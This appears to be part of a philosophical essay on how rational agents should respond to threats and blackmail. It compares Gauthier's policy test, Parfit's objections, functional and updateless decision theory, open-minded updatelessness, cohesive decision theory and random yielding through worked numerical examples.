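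Gauthier's remedy is to apply the test to policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One act of retaliation may cost the firm more than it brings in, but the firm compares its position with where it would be if it had never had the policy. Retaliating passes the test if the policy has prevented enough price cuts. But what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat would, if it failed, require the agent to bring utter disaster on herself. That disaster would outweigh everything she had gained from the policy, so she would not carry out the threat, and since she knows this, she cannot sincerely make it.

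### Applying the test to refusal

Gauthier says very little about how the target of a threat should respond. He remarks near the end that the rational response to a would-be threatener may be "a policy of threat resistance", and that threats might have no place in a world of fully rational people. His test can be applied to refusal, though he did not state the result.

A refusal policy resembles a threat more than an assurance, because the target has to act on the policy only when it has failed to deter a threatener. In the numerical example, a target that keeps refusing gets −100. Without the policy, it would have received the same threat and paid, getting −10. The policy has therefore proved foolish, and the target should do what is now best and pay. This holds whether the threatener is unconditional or has threatened by mistake.

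This makes the policy useless against a single threat. A conditional threatener who knows that the target uses Gauthier's test can work out that the target will pay, so it makes the threat and gets paid. On Gauthier's account, the target could not even intend to refuse, because it would know that it would have no reason to follow through.

A target that meets many threateners is in a better position. If its policy has already deterred n threateners who would each have cost it 10, then without the policy it would have lost 10n by now and would be about to lose another 10. Refusing one unconditional threatener costs 100, so keeping the policy passes the test once n is at least 9. Expected future benefits also count, so in the earlier example of a hundred threateners a year, two of them unconditional, the target should refuse both even if they come in January. Refusing them costs it 200, but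 without the policy it would lose 1,000 over the year.

But a threatener may be able to choose how much harm to threaten. Suppose one demands the usual 10 and threatens a loss of 2,000. The target would then lose more by refusing than the policy saves in the whole year, so it gives in, just as Gauthier's agent cannot carry out an apocalyptic threat. Conditional threateners who can do that much damage therefore have a strong incentive to threaten it. An updateless agent would still refuse if it thought that fewer than one in two hundred such threateners were unconditional, because it doesn't consider how the policy has turned out.

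The test is also partly circular. A policy passes because it has kept threateners away, and it keeps them away because they expect it to pass. If they expect the target to refuse, they stay away, and the losses the target avoids add up, giving it reason to refuse the occasional unconditional threatener. If they all expect it to give in, each refusal loses the target 100 and spares it only 10, so the policy fails the test and the target gives in. A target with no record of refusing may therefore find it hard to start, unless it can expect its early refusals to change what later threateners believe.

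### The later exchange

Gauthier replied to the story of the coconut in "Rationality and the Rational Aim", a chapter of *Reading Parfit* (1997). Parfit answered in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), which follows Gauthier's view through successive revisions. He had finished the paper in 1994, and it does not deal with Gauthier's most recent work.

Gauthier originally held that if someone acquires a disposition because he reasonably believes it will make his life go better, it is rational for him to act on it. Gauthier accepted that this meant refusing to hand over a coconut and being blown up for it, and wrote "We are unmoved". He later revised his view, holding that it is rational to act on the disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. The man with the coconut loses that reason when he hears the bomber's threat,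 so he may hand it over. This is close to the test in *Assure and Threaten*, since both depend on whether the commitment has so far benefited the agent.

Parfit therefore changes the story. Suppose the man would already have died if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. Suppose too that a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Becoming a threat-ignorer did make his life go better, so on the revised view he should still refuse and die. Parfit asks why anyone should remain a threat-ignorer, at the cost of his life, merely because being one once saved it.

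The numerical example has the same problem. Suppose a target has turned away nine threateners and expects to meet no more after the current one. By Gauthier's test, it should refuse and lose 100, rather than give in and lose 10, because of savings it will keep either way. In a footnote to *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier does allow that a person may reasonably change his mind when circumstances differ significantly from those he expected, and the arrival of a rescue party may qualify. But he puts off saying how to judge such changes, and the footnote would not help a target that had foreseen all this when it adopted the policy.

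Parfit suggests that Gauthier could retreat once more and say that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it makes one's life go better. The man could then rationally give up the coconut. But a farmer who has already had his neighbour's help could also rationally break his promise to help in return, since being trustworthy benefits him while he is negotiating and may stop benefiting him once it is his turn to help. Gauthier wanted to show that keeping agreements is rational even when it leaves one worse off. Parfit objects that no version of the view supports this conclusion without also requiring people to die rather than give up a coconut.

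One might reply that the man's disposition was too crude, and that he should have become someone who ignores threats except when that would be disastrous. Gauthier answered that any such exception might have made the disposition less valuable in advance, and Parfit accepts this for the sake of argument. But Parfit also says that it would be in the man's interests to have a further disposition, to lose his dispositions whenever they become disastrous, and that by Gauthier's own theory it would be rational to act on it. Among transparent people, it is doubtful that having this further disposition would be in his interests. It would help him once a threat had been made, but a bomber who could see it beforehand would know that threats would make the man stop ignoring them, and so would have a reason to threaten him again.

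The exchange also covers what Parfit calls Schelling's Case. A robber says that he will start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, and the robber gives up because he can see that threats no longer work. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier called such acts rational because they convince the robber that threats won't work on the man. Parfit then supposes that the robber watched him take the drug and knows what it does. The burning now achieves nothing, but it still comes from an advantageous disposition, so Gauthier's view implies that it is still rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

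Gauthier had also argued that one cannot consistently accept a policy of deterrence and reject the acts it requires. David Lewis had denied this, holding that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but irrational to retaliate. Parfit sides with Lewis. A deterrent policy needs the intention, or the disposition, to retaliate, but not the retaliation itself, which is only an unwelcome side effect. Similarly, others' belief that the target would refuse keeps conditional threateners away, while a refusal comes too late to affect the threat that prompted it.

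This seems right about a single threat, but it is less clear that an agent whom others can read accurately could be disposed to ignore threats and yet give in when threatened. Parfit's former slave manages this only by acquiring a false belief, and if he were going to realize it was false when the bomber threatened him, a good enough observer would have foreseen that. Gauthier can fairly say that such an agent has to deceive itself to be safe. Parfit thinks this is merely an unfortunate fact about some situations, since anyone might be better off with crazy beliefs if others rewarded people for holding them, and the beliefs would still be crazy.

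### Paying one dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz points out that functional decision theory closely resembles the view Gauthier defended in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). That view implied that a man should let himself be blown up over a coconut, and Gauthier had abandoned it by 1994. Schwarz's own objection to functional decision theory uses a similar but milder case. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She predicts people's responses extremely well, but not infallibly. You are certain that you will never face such a situation again, so refusing would not protect you later.

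Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay the blackmailer. Under functional decision theory, he says, you should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. He objects that you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

Schwarz's case works only if the blackmailer is even more reliable than he specifies. By Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation for an imperfect blackmailer, a functional agent refuses only if the chance that the blackmailer threatens a refuser is below the demand divided by the harm. If the demand is $1 and ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the limit is one in a million. A blackmailer who wrongly threatens one refuser in ten thousand is extremely reliable by ordinary standards, but a functional agent still pays her. If she threatens fewer than one refuser in a million, the theory does recommend ruin, and Schwarz's objection stands.

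One reader objected in the comments that the comparison is unfair, because someone who really will refuse a perfect predictor never receives the threat. Schwarz answered that he had meant an imperfect predictor. The reader also argued that refusers still do better on average if the predictor's mistakes are rare enough. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish functional agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right measure. He would compare how well agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however they came to face them. On that measure, the agent who pays $1 does far better than the agent who is ruined. Defenders of refusal also want to count the problems an agent avoids, and Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

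A commenter on the forum LessWrong offers another defence, which is that you cannot assume you are the real victim. You might be the hypothetical victim whose choice the blackmailer is working out before she decides whether to write, in which case refusing would ensure that the real letter never arrived. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He understands the commenter's point but finds no argument that it bears on what it is rational to do.

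He also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory relies on impossible suppositions, a gap they admit. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the functional agent reasoned like that, it could conclude both that refusing would prevent the letter and that it would not. Without some other way to reason from such suppositions, it is unclear what the theory recommends except where the answer seems obvious.

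*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, by Schwarz, challenges the claim that agents with the right dispositions do better. In Newcomb's Problem, you can take a closed box, or that box and another containing $1,000. A predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expects you to leave the $1,000. People disposed to take only the closed box usually end up richer. But Schwarz imagines a second predictor who puts a million in the closed box only for people who would have taken both boxes in the original problem. In her game, those people leave with $1,001,000 and the others with $1,000. Schwarz considers this game no less fair, so which disposition does better depends on which predictor one is more likely to meet. A commenter replied that in everyday life many people reward trustworthiness and very few punish it. A similar reply could defend refusing blackmail,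 since people who prey on known payers are presumably much more common than people who reward them. But this is an empirical claim, and it would not show that refusing is rational everywhere.

### What each view recommends

On Schwarz's account, an agent that follows causal decision theory and has bound itself in advance makes no decision when it is threatened. It carries out its plan like an automaton, so it can refuse without rationally deciding to refuse.

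Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), which Gauthier calls groundbreaking, defends resolute choice, a way of refusing that doesn't require the agent to be an automaton or hold a false belief. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best as a whole and later acts on it because it is the plan, even where a fresh comparison of the remaining acts would favour something else, though it remains free to do otherwise. McClennen argues that an agent who cannot trust its own later choices must give up good plans or spend resources on devices to enforce them, as Schelling's buyer does with his bet, while a resolute agent need do neither. A resolute agent judges the plan by what it knew when it adopted it, whereas an updateless agent uses a prior that it held before it knew anything about the case. Unlike Gauthier's agent of 1994, a resolute agent keeps to a good plan that has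 turned out badly, provided that it foresaw the possibility.

The table applies each view to the payoffs used throughout. The entries for resolute choice and for Gauthier extend their general accounts to refusal.

| View | Adopt a refusal policy? | Keep it once threatened? | Withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Yes, if the agent can bind itself visibly before the threatener decides | No, if it is still free to choose: paying costs 10 and refusing costs 100 | Yes, as soon as keeping the policy would cause more harm than dropping it |
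| Evidential decision theory | Yes, and also when refusing is only a sign that no threat is coming | Yes while the letter is unopened; no once the agent has read the threat | Yes, once dropping the policy indicates a better outcome, given what the agent now knows |
| Updateless decision theory | Yes, if by its prior fewer than 10 percent of threateners are unconditional | Yes, even when facing an unconditional threatener | No, if its prior already allowed for what it has learned |
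| Resolute choice | Yes, if refusing is the best plan as a whole | Yes, in circumstances that the plan foresaw | Only if circumstances differ from those it planned for |
| Gauthier's test | Only if the agent can expect that keeping the policy will leave it no worse off than never having adopted it | No for a single threat (−100 against −10); yes if the policy saves enough elsewhere | Yes, once keeping it would leave the agent worse off than if it had never adopted it |

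## The case for commitments that can be withdrawn

Parfit's former slave died because he kept to a policy that had become disastrous. A natural response is that a sensible agent would drop a commitment once it proved harmful, but a bomber who foresaw this would again have had a reason to threaten him. Whether the response succeeds depends on what "withdraw it if it proves harmful" means. An agent might list exceptions when it makes the commitment, drop the commitment whenever keeping it looks harmful, or drop it only if the agent finds that it would never have made the commitment had it thought of some possibility it missed.

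### Exceptions written in advance

A policy covers every situation the agent can foresee, so refusing threats except in stated circumstances is also a policy. An agent that gives in to a threat when one of those circumstances arises is keeping its commitment rather than withdrawing it.

Such exceptions can greatly reduce a target's expected losses. Suppose a target assigns a 96 percent chance to a quiet world with no unconditional threateners, and a 4 percent chance to a hostile world where half of all threateners are unconditional. If it always gives in, it loses 10 per threatener. If it always refuses, it loses nothing in the quiet world and 50 per threatener in the hostile one, or 2 on average. A better policy is to refuse unless it finds good evidence that its world is hostile. If that evidence always appears in the hostile world and never in the quiet one, the target loses 10 per threatener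 in the hostile world and nothing in the quiet one, or 0.4 on average. An updateless agent with this prior would adopt the exception because it is part of the best policy.

The exception must depend on something that threateners don't control. If conditional threateners in the quiet world could fake the evidence, the target would lose 10 in both worlds. A target that refuses unless the threatened harm exceeds 500 has the same problem, because anyone who can threaten a loss of 600 will do so.

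Making an exception for unconditional threateners would give conditional threateners a reason to become unconditional. If a target could reliably identify unconditional threateners, and they made up 2 percent of the total, giving in only to them would reduce its average loss to 0.2, from the 2 it loses by refusing everyone. But their share would probably rise above 2 percent once others saw that the target gave in to them.

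Exceptions also help only in situations the agent has thought of. In an online discussion of commitment races, one contributor suggested that agents could avoid committing rashly by making their commitments conditional. Another replied that finding the right conditions may take a very long time, and that an agent in a race is under pressure to commit before it has found them.

### Dropping the commitment whenever it looks costly

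Suppose the target instead drops its refusal policy whenever it would lose more by refusing than by giving in. A known refuser deters conditional threateners, so apart from occasional mistakes, the only threats it receives come from unconditional threateners, against whom it loses more by refusing. Keeping the policy therefore looks harmful whenever it is tested, and the target withdraws it every time, like an agent with no commitment. Conditional threateners who foresee this will threaten it too. In the earlier example of a hundred threateners a year, the target then loses 1,000 instead of 200. This argument is an inference from the numerical example, not a published result, but it assumes only that threateners know how the target behaves.

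Waiting for a longer record won't solve the target's problem, because the record doesn't include the people it deterred from making threats. If the target refused for ten years and received twenty threats, all of them would be from unconditional threateners, whose share would then appear to be 100 percent. To judge the policy fairly, the target has to estimate how many people would have threatened it if it had been known to give in.

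So the loss from a single threat is a poor reason to withdraw, since the target accepted the risk of exactly that loss when it adopted the policy. Philosophers who defend resolute choice make a related point about when an agent should reopen a question it has settled. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that a rational agent can act on a plan against its present preferences, and some of these arguments turn on whether it is rational not to reconsider. A target that planned for an unconditional threatener and then meets one has learned which case it is in, but it has not learned that it planned badly. (Gauthier's test, which also looks at how the policy has turned out, is less strict than this.)

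### Possibilities the agent had not conceived of

An agent has a better reason to withdraw a commitment if it overlooked something that would have changed its mind at the start. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) develop a rule for this case. They distinguish being uncertain of a possibility, which means giving it some probability, from being unaware of it, which means giving it no probability at all because the agent has never thought of it. Someone playing a board game without knowing one of the rules is unaware in this sense. Awareness growth is thinking of such a possibility for the first time, as when the player discovers the rule halfway through the game.

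They are concerned about advanced AI systems that commit themselves early. In a commitment race, an agent known to be updateless has an advantage over one that is not, so a system might adopt an updateless policy before it has considered much that matters. For example, it might not have imagined that those it will bargain with have different ideas about what is fair.

An updateless agent acts on its prior, which doesn't cover possibilities the agent never thought of. Ordinary learning can't add them, because it only eliminates possibilities that the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. An agent that becomes aware of a new possibility (awareness growth) therefore needs a new prior.

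Macé and colleagues describe two ways to respond. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. It is consistent over time, but it does badly if its prior left out something important, and it may have no plan to follow if, for instance, it discovers that the act it had planned is impossible. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start over everything it is now aware of, and from then on it follows the policy that is best by that prior. They call this rule "ex-ante optimal" (best beforehand). The agent now considers more possibilities than it did at the start, but it still does not act on what it has since learned about which one is real.

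The agent can choose only among policies consistent with what it has already done, so being open-minded does not release it from an external commitment device. Suppose a target has put down a deposit, as Schelling describes, that it loses if it pays the threatener. If the deposit is large enough, the target should keep refusing however common it now thinks unconditional threateners are, because paying would still leave it worse off than refusing.

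### The worked case

Macé and colleagues explain their rule using a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Alice faces an opponent who predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If he drives on, she loses 1 by swerving and 10 by driving on. If he swerves and she drives on, she loses nothing. A normal opponent drives on only if he predicts that she will swerve, while a "crazy" one drives on whatever her policy is. These correspond to the conditional and the unconditional threatener. Alice's losses are one tenth of the target's in the numerical example, but the break-even point is the same, so the larger numbers can replace hers.

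At first, the target conceives only of conditional threateners who can read its policy. By its prior, a policy of paying would bring −10 and a policy of refusing would bring 0. It commits to refusing and expects that nobody will ever threaten it. Then someone does. On the target's picture of the world this could not happen, and the surprise leads it to realise that some threateners may not care what its policy is. (It might have concluded instead that it had misread the letter, but the example assumes that it thinks of the right explanation.)

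The target now asks what probability p it should have assigned to unconditional threateners at the start. It pays if p is above the usual break-even point of one tenth and refuses otherwise.

If the agent decides that p should have been 2 percent, it refuses to pay and loses 100, as any updateless agent with that prior would, even though it can work out that the threatener it faces must be unconditional. If it decides that p should have been one half, it pays, because refusing would lose 50 on average and paying loses only 10.

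| Target's rule when the threat arrives | p should have been 2% | p should have been 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the policy whenever it looks costly | Pays | Pays |
| Closed-minded | Refuses | Refuses |
| Open-minded | Refuses | Pays |

Of the three targets, only the open-minded one bases its response on whether its original commitment was a mistake. When p is 2 percent, the policy was good but unlucky, so the target keeps it and loses 100.

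The result of −10 for paying already accounts for conditional threateners, who threaten any target they expect to pay once the threat has widened the target's awareness. Macé and colleagues acknowledge that such threateners can exploit an open-minded agent, but reply that an agent that endorses its revised prior has to accept exploitation in some circumstances, because it now regards the alternative policy as worse.

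### Where the revised prior comes from

The rule takes the revised prior as an input, so the target still has to work out what p should have been, which is difficult. Macé and colleagues mention the principle of indifference, under which the target would give each type of threatener a probability of one half and pay. They call this example unrealistic. They suggest it would be slightly more realistic for the target to consider the evolutionary processes that shape how others reason, and to estimate how often these produce someone who carries on regardless.

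Reverse Bayesianism is a popular proposal about how beliefs should change after awareness growth. It requires the agent to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities it had already considered. If the target thought that careful conditional threateners were three times as common as careless ones, it should still think so after it has thought of unconditional ones. But the proposal doesn't directly constrain the probability of the new possibility, which is the only number the target needs here. Critics add that the ratios should sometimes change, because a discovery can affect how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other.

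Another problem is that, as Macé and colleagues define open-mindedness, an agent revises its prior only when its awareness grows, not when it corrects an ordinary mistake. Two targets can therefore agree about everything relevant and still act differently. Suppose both now think that p should have been 30 percent. One had never thought of unconditional threateners, so it revises its prior and pays. The other had thought of them but carelessly put their share at 2 percent, so it keeps its prior and refuses. Macé and colleagues find it plausible that agents should also be able to revisit commitments after discovering better principles for setting priors, but they do not work this out.

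Such an extension seems right, but it carries a risk that they do not discuss. If any belief that the prior was wrong can justify a revision, the target must not treat the threat in front of it as proof that the prior was wrong. It may use only reasoning it could have done before any threat arrived. Otherwise, after each threat from an unconditional threatener, the target will conclude that it should have expected more such threateners, p will rise above one tenth, and the target will again drop its policy whenever the policy looks harmful.

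Later work allows an agent to revise its prior in more circumstances. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a reference entry that Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in probabilities "without fully updating on evidence". The reason it gives is that updateless decision theory (UDT), in some senses, does not learn. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, opens with a variant of a standard puzzle called counterfactual mugging. In the standard version, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and, when it lands tails, asks you for money. He explains that he would have given you much more on heads, but only if you are someone who pays on tails. By your prior, being someone who pays is the better policy. In the variant, the predictor asks for money repeatedly after a single toss. Each payment still looks worthwhile by the prior, so an updateless agent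 goes on paying. Similarly, a target whose prior treats the figure of 2 percent as certain will go on refusing even if it suffers the harm every day for a year.

### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposed a very similar rule but did not discuss unawareness. He was answering Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who had argued that if a decision theory leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the theory.

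One of their cases is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will have to leave the Garden of Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, because a single piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. She therefore takes every piece and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have had nearly all the apple and stayed in Eden.

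Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself faces a different decision problem, with more options, and that her success there does not justify what a theory recommends to Eve. That defense would work if no theory could save Eve without binding, but some can. The same reply applies to a causal theorist who defends a target's decision to pay by saying that the target would have bound itself to refuse if it could. Schwarz is more sympathetic to the criticized view and is inclined to think that an ideally rational agent must be able to bind itself.

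Meacham's alternative is cohesive decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have bound itself to do if it had been able. Let s be a strategy that selects an act in every decision problem the agent could face. Let ic(w : s) be the agent's initial credence (its degree of belief) that the outcome will be w, supposing that it follows s, and let iu(w) be the value it initially placed on w. The cohesive expected utility of the strategy is

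CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) · iu(w),

summed over all possible outcomes. The agent performs whatever act the best strategy selects for its present situation. It needs no willpower and need not have made any plan or commitment earlier.

In a footnote, Meacham says he prefers to interpret an agent's "initial credences" as either the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence or the initial credences of an ideal subject in its situation. He finds it arbitrary to interpret them literally, as the first credences the agent ever had.

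If a target never thought of unconditional threateners, what it should do depends on which initial credences it consults. If it consults the ones it actually started with, it refuses to pay, as a closed-minded agent would. The credences it ought to have started with presumably cover unconditional threateners, so if it consults those, it pays when the share of such threateners is above one tenth, as an open-minded agent would. This second answer extends Meacham's theory to a case he does not discuss.

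Several people asked Meacham why anyone should act on her initial credences when she has better ones now. He answers that if they assume it is reasonable to maximise expected utility by one's current credences, they are assuming the theory in dispute. He adds that agents do use what they learn under his theory, because a strategy can select different acts after different evidence. For example, the target in the hostile world starts paying once it has evidence that its world is hostile.

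He admits that the theory has strange consequences. For example, an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects that she will drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even though she will probably drink. Refusing threats can go wrong in the same way. The best strategy is to deal openly with known threateners and refuse their threats, so a target might deal with them even though it expects to lose its nerve, and then pay every time.

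On this approach, and on the open-minded rule, "withdrawal" is a slightly misleading word, because the target never bound itself to anything. It has discovered a mistake about which policy it had reason to follow, and it can coherently correct that mistake. But others will find such a target harder to predict, since they have to work out which policy it will come to regard as the right one.

### A clause for what one did not think of

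A contributor to the discussion of commitment races proposed a practical version. The agent commits never to give in to bullying, using its best current definition of bullying and its best current guess at how to respond. It adds an exception for cases where it can honestly say "I didn't think of X". X can't be just any new belief, because the response will deter others only if they expect the agent to carry it out in ordinary cases.

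The clause would help two agents that have each committed to punish unfair demands but define fairness differently. Economists have proposed several formulas for dividing the gains from a bargain, which can give different answers. If each agent has committed to punishing anyone who asks for more than its own formula allows, an honest offer from one may look unfair to the other, and they will fight. An agent with the clause can recognise that the other is using a reasonable formula it had not considered, and refrain from punishing it.

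Like listed exceptions, this clause is coherent because the agent announces it beforehand and others can take it into account. But it describes a kind of discovery instead of naming a circumstance, so the agent has to judge whether a given case qualifies. A target facing a loss of 100 has a strong motive to persuade itself that it has just thought of something new. A strict version would also apply the open-minded test, which requires the target to show that the new consideration would have changed its original decision.

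The same contributor noticed that there may be no time to use the clause. A threatener can set a deadline so short that the target can act only on conclusions it has already reached, just as a car dealer may insist that an offer lapses if the buyer goes home to think it over. An agent that had wrongly punished someone could pay compensation and offer proof, at some sacrifice to itself, that its mistake was honest. This might repair a broken deal, but it would not help after Parfit's bomb had gone off.

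### Could the agent allow for the unknown from the start?

One critic of the open-minded rule argued that the agent needs no special provision for awareness growth. If it knows that its picture of the world may be incomplete, it can give some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", then choose the commitment with the highest expected value and keep it. The critic added that an agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it should already have moved them.

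Macé and colleagues accept that an agent should include a catch-all, and that doing so might prevent some bad commitments, but they reply that the agent must still decide what to do when it later thinks of a specific possibility the catch-all covered. Suppose the target gives 5 percent to the catch-all and guesses that it would lose 40 on average by refusing if the catch-all were true. Refusing then has an expected loss of 2, so the target commits to it. Later someone threatens the target, which thinks of unconditional threateners for the first time and concludes that it should have given them 30 percent. By the original prior, it should still refuse. By the revised prior, it would lose 30 by refusing and 10 by paying, so it should pay. The catch-all helped the target decide whether to adopt the policy, but it doesn't determine which prior the target should use to decide whether to keep it.

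They also deny that the agent expects its beliefs to move in a particular direction. The agent may expect to think of new possibilities without expecting them to favour paying over refusing. Before it conceives of unconditional threateners, it has no expectations about them to act on.

The critic is right about agents that have already thought of everything relevant. A target that knows about unconditional threateners can estimate p, choose its policy and keep to it, so the open-minded rule and the ordinary updateless rule lead to the same choice. A large catch-all can also be a good reason to delay committing. But the target can do little more than guess the loss from refusing under a hypothesis with no content. If it had guessed 250 instead of 40, its expected loss would have been 12.5 and it would never have committed to refusing.

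### Does the rule apply to itself?

If an agent should withdraw harmful commitments, it may have to withdraw its commitment to withdrawing them. An agent that drops commitments whenever they look harmful ends up in a cycle. When it faces no threat, it can see that this habit attracts conditional threateners and leaves it 800 a year worse off than firm refusal would, so it drops the habit. When a threat arrives, resuming the habit would save it 90, so it does. The agent can avoid this cycle only by keeping at least one commitment even when doing so leaves it worse off. This argument, too, is an inference from the numerical example.

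Meacham uses a more general test, taken from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A decision rule is self-recommending if, by its own standard, its followers behave in one of the best possible ways. Causal decision theory fails the test in Satan's Apple, since Eve would expect to do better by following some other rule. A causal target that drops its commitments under pressure fails too, because before any threat it can see that firm refusers do better. But Meacham does not require a rule to pass when an agent expects its beliefs to change for some reason other than learning from evidence. Awareness growth is such a change, so if an open-minded agent sometimes prefers to close its mind, that does not show that its rule is defective.

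An open-minded agent may well want to commit itself permanently to a known policy. Macé and colleagues define their rule only up to a given point in time, and they note that such an agent might later do better by making this commitment. They think this requires at least one of three conditions: being open-minded takes more computation, the agent thinks open-mindedness could lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse, or others respond differently to an open-minded agent.

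They give no numbers for the conditions, but we can illustrate them with the example. Suppose a target believes that p is 2 percent, but expects that clever threateners would persuade it that p should have been one half. If it stays open-minded, it will pay and lose 10 per threatener, whereas closing its mind now would reduce the average loss to 2. Or suppose that nobody can talk the target into anything, but that conditional threateners find it harder to read when it is open-minded, and 5 percent of the time wrongly expect it to pay. Its probability of suffering the harm is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.9 percent, so it loses 6.9 on average instead of 2.

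In both cases the target closes its mind because its own rule favours doing so. This is not a contradiction, just as a parliament does not contradict itself when it repeals a law by the ordinary procedure. But the target can't count on reversing the step. Once closed-minded, it will ignore the next possibility it discovers, even one that would have persuaded it to stay open-minded. To weigh that loss, it would need to model how its own beliefs might change as its awareness grows, and Macé and colleagues say their framework does not yet include such a model.

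## The case for yielding some of the time and for making failed refusals less costly

Even an open-minded target loses 100 to every unconditional threatener if it judges its refusal policy sound. Two proposals would reduce this loss without giving conditional threateners a reason to threaten. In the first, the target yields at random, as often as it can without making threats profitable. In the second, the target responds to threats as it otherwise would, but arranges for less damage when it refuses and the threatener carries out the threat.

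### How often a target can afford to yield

Yudkowsky explains random yielding with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers will offer only $1 to a player known to accept anything. A player who rejects every offer below $5 gives them a reason to offer $5, but gets nothing from a proposer who insists on keeping $6. Yudkowsky suggests accepting that proposal with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then averages slightly less than $5, so it would have done better to propose an even split. The responder averages about $3.33 instead of getting nothing.

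The same reasoning gives a limit for threats in general. Suppose the threatener gains g if the target obeys, loses c if it carries out the threat, and would get f from fair dealing. If the target yields with probability y, a threat is worth yg − (1 − y)c to the threatener. This is no more than f as long as

y ≤ (f + c)/(g + c).

If the target yields with exactly the limiting probability, the threatener is indifferent between threatening and not threatening, so the target should yield slightly less often. Equivalently, the target has to refuse with probability at least (g − f)/(g + c). The target's losses do not appear in the formula because they don't affect whether threatening is worthwhile for the threatener.

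A second case is a version of Chicken. If both drivers go straight, each loses 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5. If both swerve, neither gains or loses anything. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each an average of 2 and can be treated as the fair outcome. If one driver instead commits to going straight, the other can swerve with probability up to 102/105, or about 97 percent, without giving the committed driver more than 2 on average.

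The table sets these two cases beside the blackmail example used so far.

| Case | g | c | f | Highest chance of yielding | Target's average result at that limit | Result of always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for $6 of $10 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 5/6 (83%) | 3.3 | 0 |
| Chicken | 5 | 100 | 2 | 102/105 (97%) | −3.8 | −100 |
| Blackmail | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1/21 (5%) | −95.7 | −100 |

The last two columns give the target's result when the threatener makes its demand anyway. Random yielding removes nearly all of the loss in Chicken but almost none in the blackmail case.

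The difference comes mostly from what the threatener risks. The driver in Chicken risks 100 to gain 3 more than the coin toss would give him, so a 3 percent chance of a crash is enough to deter him. The blackmailer risks 1 to gain 20, so its threats have to fail twenty times out of twenty-one to deter it. If the blackmailer lost 100 instead of 1 by carrying out the threat, the target could yield five times in six and would lose 25 on average. The rule therefore helps most against threateners who would hurt themselves badly by carrying out their threats, and threateners who can choose between threats have a strong reason to pick one that would hurt them little.

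It also matters whether the two sides have anything to offer each other. The players in the first two cases can both gain from a fair deal, whereas the blackmailer's alternative is to get nothing. If the blackmailer could earn 15 by trading honestly with the target, the target could yield up to 16 times in 21.

The limit falls as the demand rises, so a proposer who wants to keep $7 should succeed less than five times in seven, and one who wants $9 less than five times in nine. Yudkowsky would set the acceptance rate further below the limit for larger demands, so that a proposer does slightly worse the more it asks for. A demand slightly above the fair share may reflect an honest disagreement about what is fair, and the responder rejects it only occasionally. The proposer may still have a different idea of fairness and punish those rejections. One reader proposed the simpler rule of accepting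 with a probability equal to the share offered. An even split is again the proposer's best choice, but the responder accepts an offer of $4 only 40 percent of the time instead of 83 percent, so the players lose more money to rejections.

### What the rule costs and what it requires

Against a driver who always goes straight, the rule gives an average of −3.8, while always swerving gives −1. Against an unconditional blackmailer, the rule gives −95.7, while paying gives −10. The target accepts this extra loss to discourage everyone else.

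Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common such threateners are. Suppose the other drivers accept the coin toss unless going straight gives them a better outcome. A driver who never swerves for a committed opponent does better than one who always swerves only if fewer than about 3 percent of opponents are unresponsive. Random yielding raises this threshold to about 51 percent. In the blackmail example, it raises the threshold only from 10 percent to 10.4 percent. These figures follow from the payoffs and are not in the original proposals, but they show that random yielding can help much more in some kinds of conflict than in others.

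The target also needs to know the threatener's payoffs. If the driver in Chicken would lose only 50 in a crash and the target still swerves 97 percent of the time, the driver gets about 3.4 on average by going straight, which is more than the coin toss gives. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by carrying out their threats. Supporters of random yielding advise a target that knows nothing about these payoffs never to yield.

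For random yielding to work, the threatener has to believe the target's stated odds of refusing. A target that faces many threats can publish a record of its responses, but one that expects a single threat has no such record. The target also has to follow the policy when the random choice is to refuse. That refusal harms it as much as any other, so a causal agent that is still free to choose will ignore the random choice and yield.

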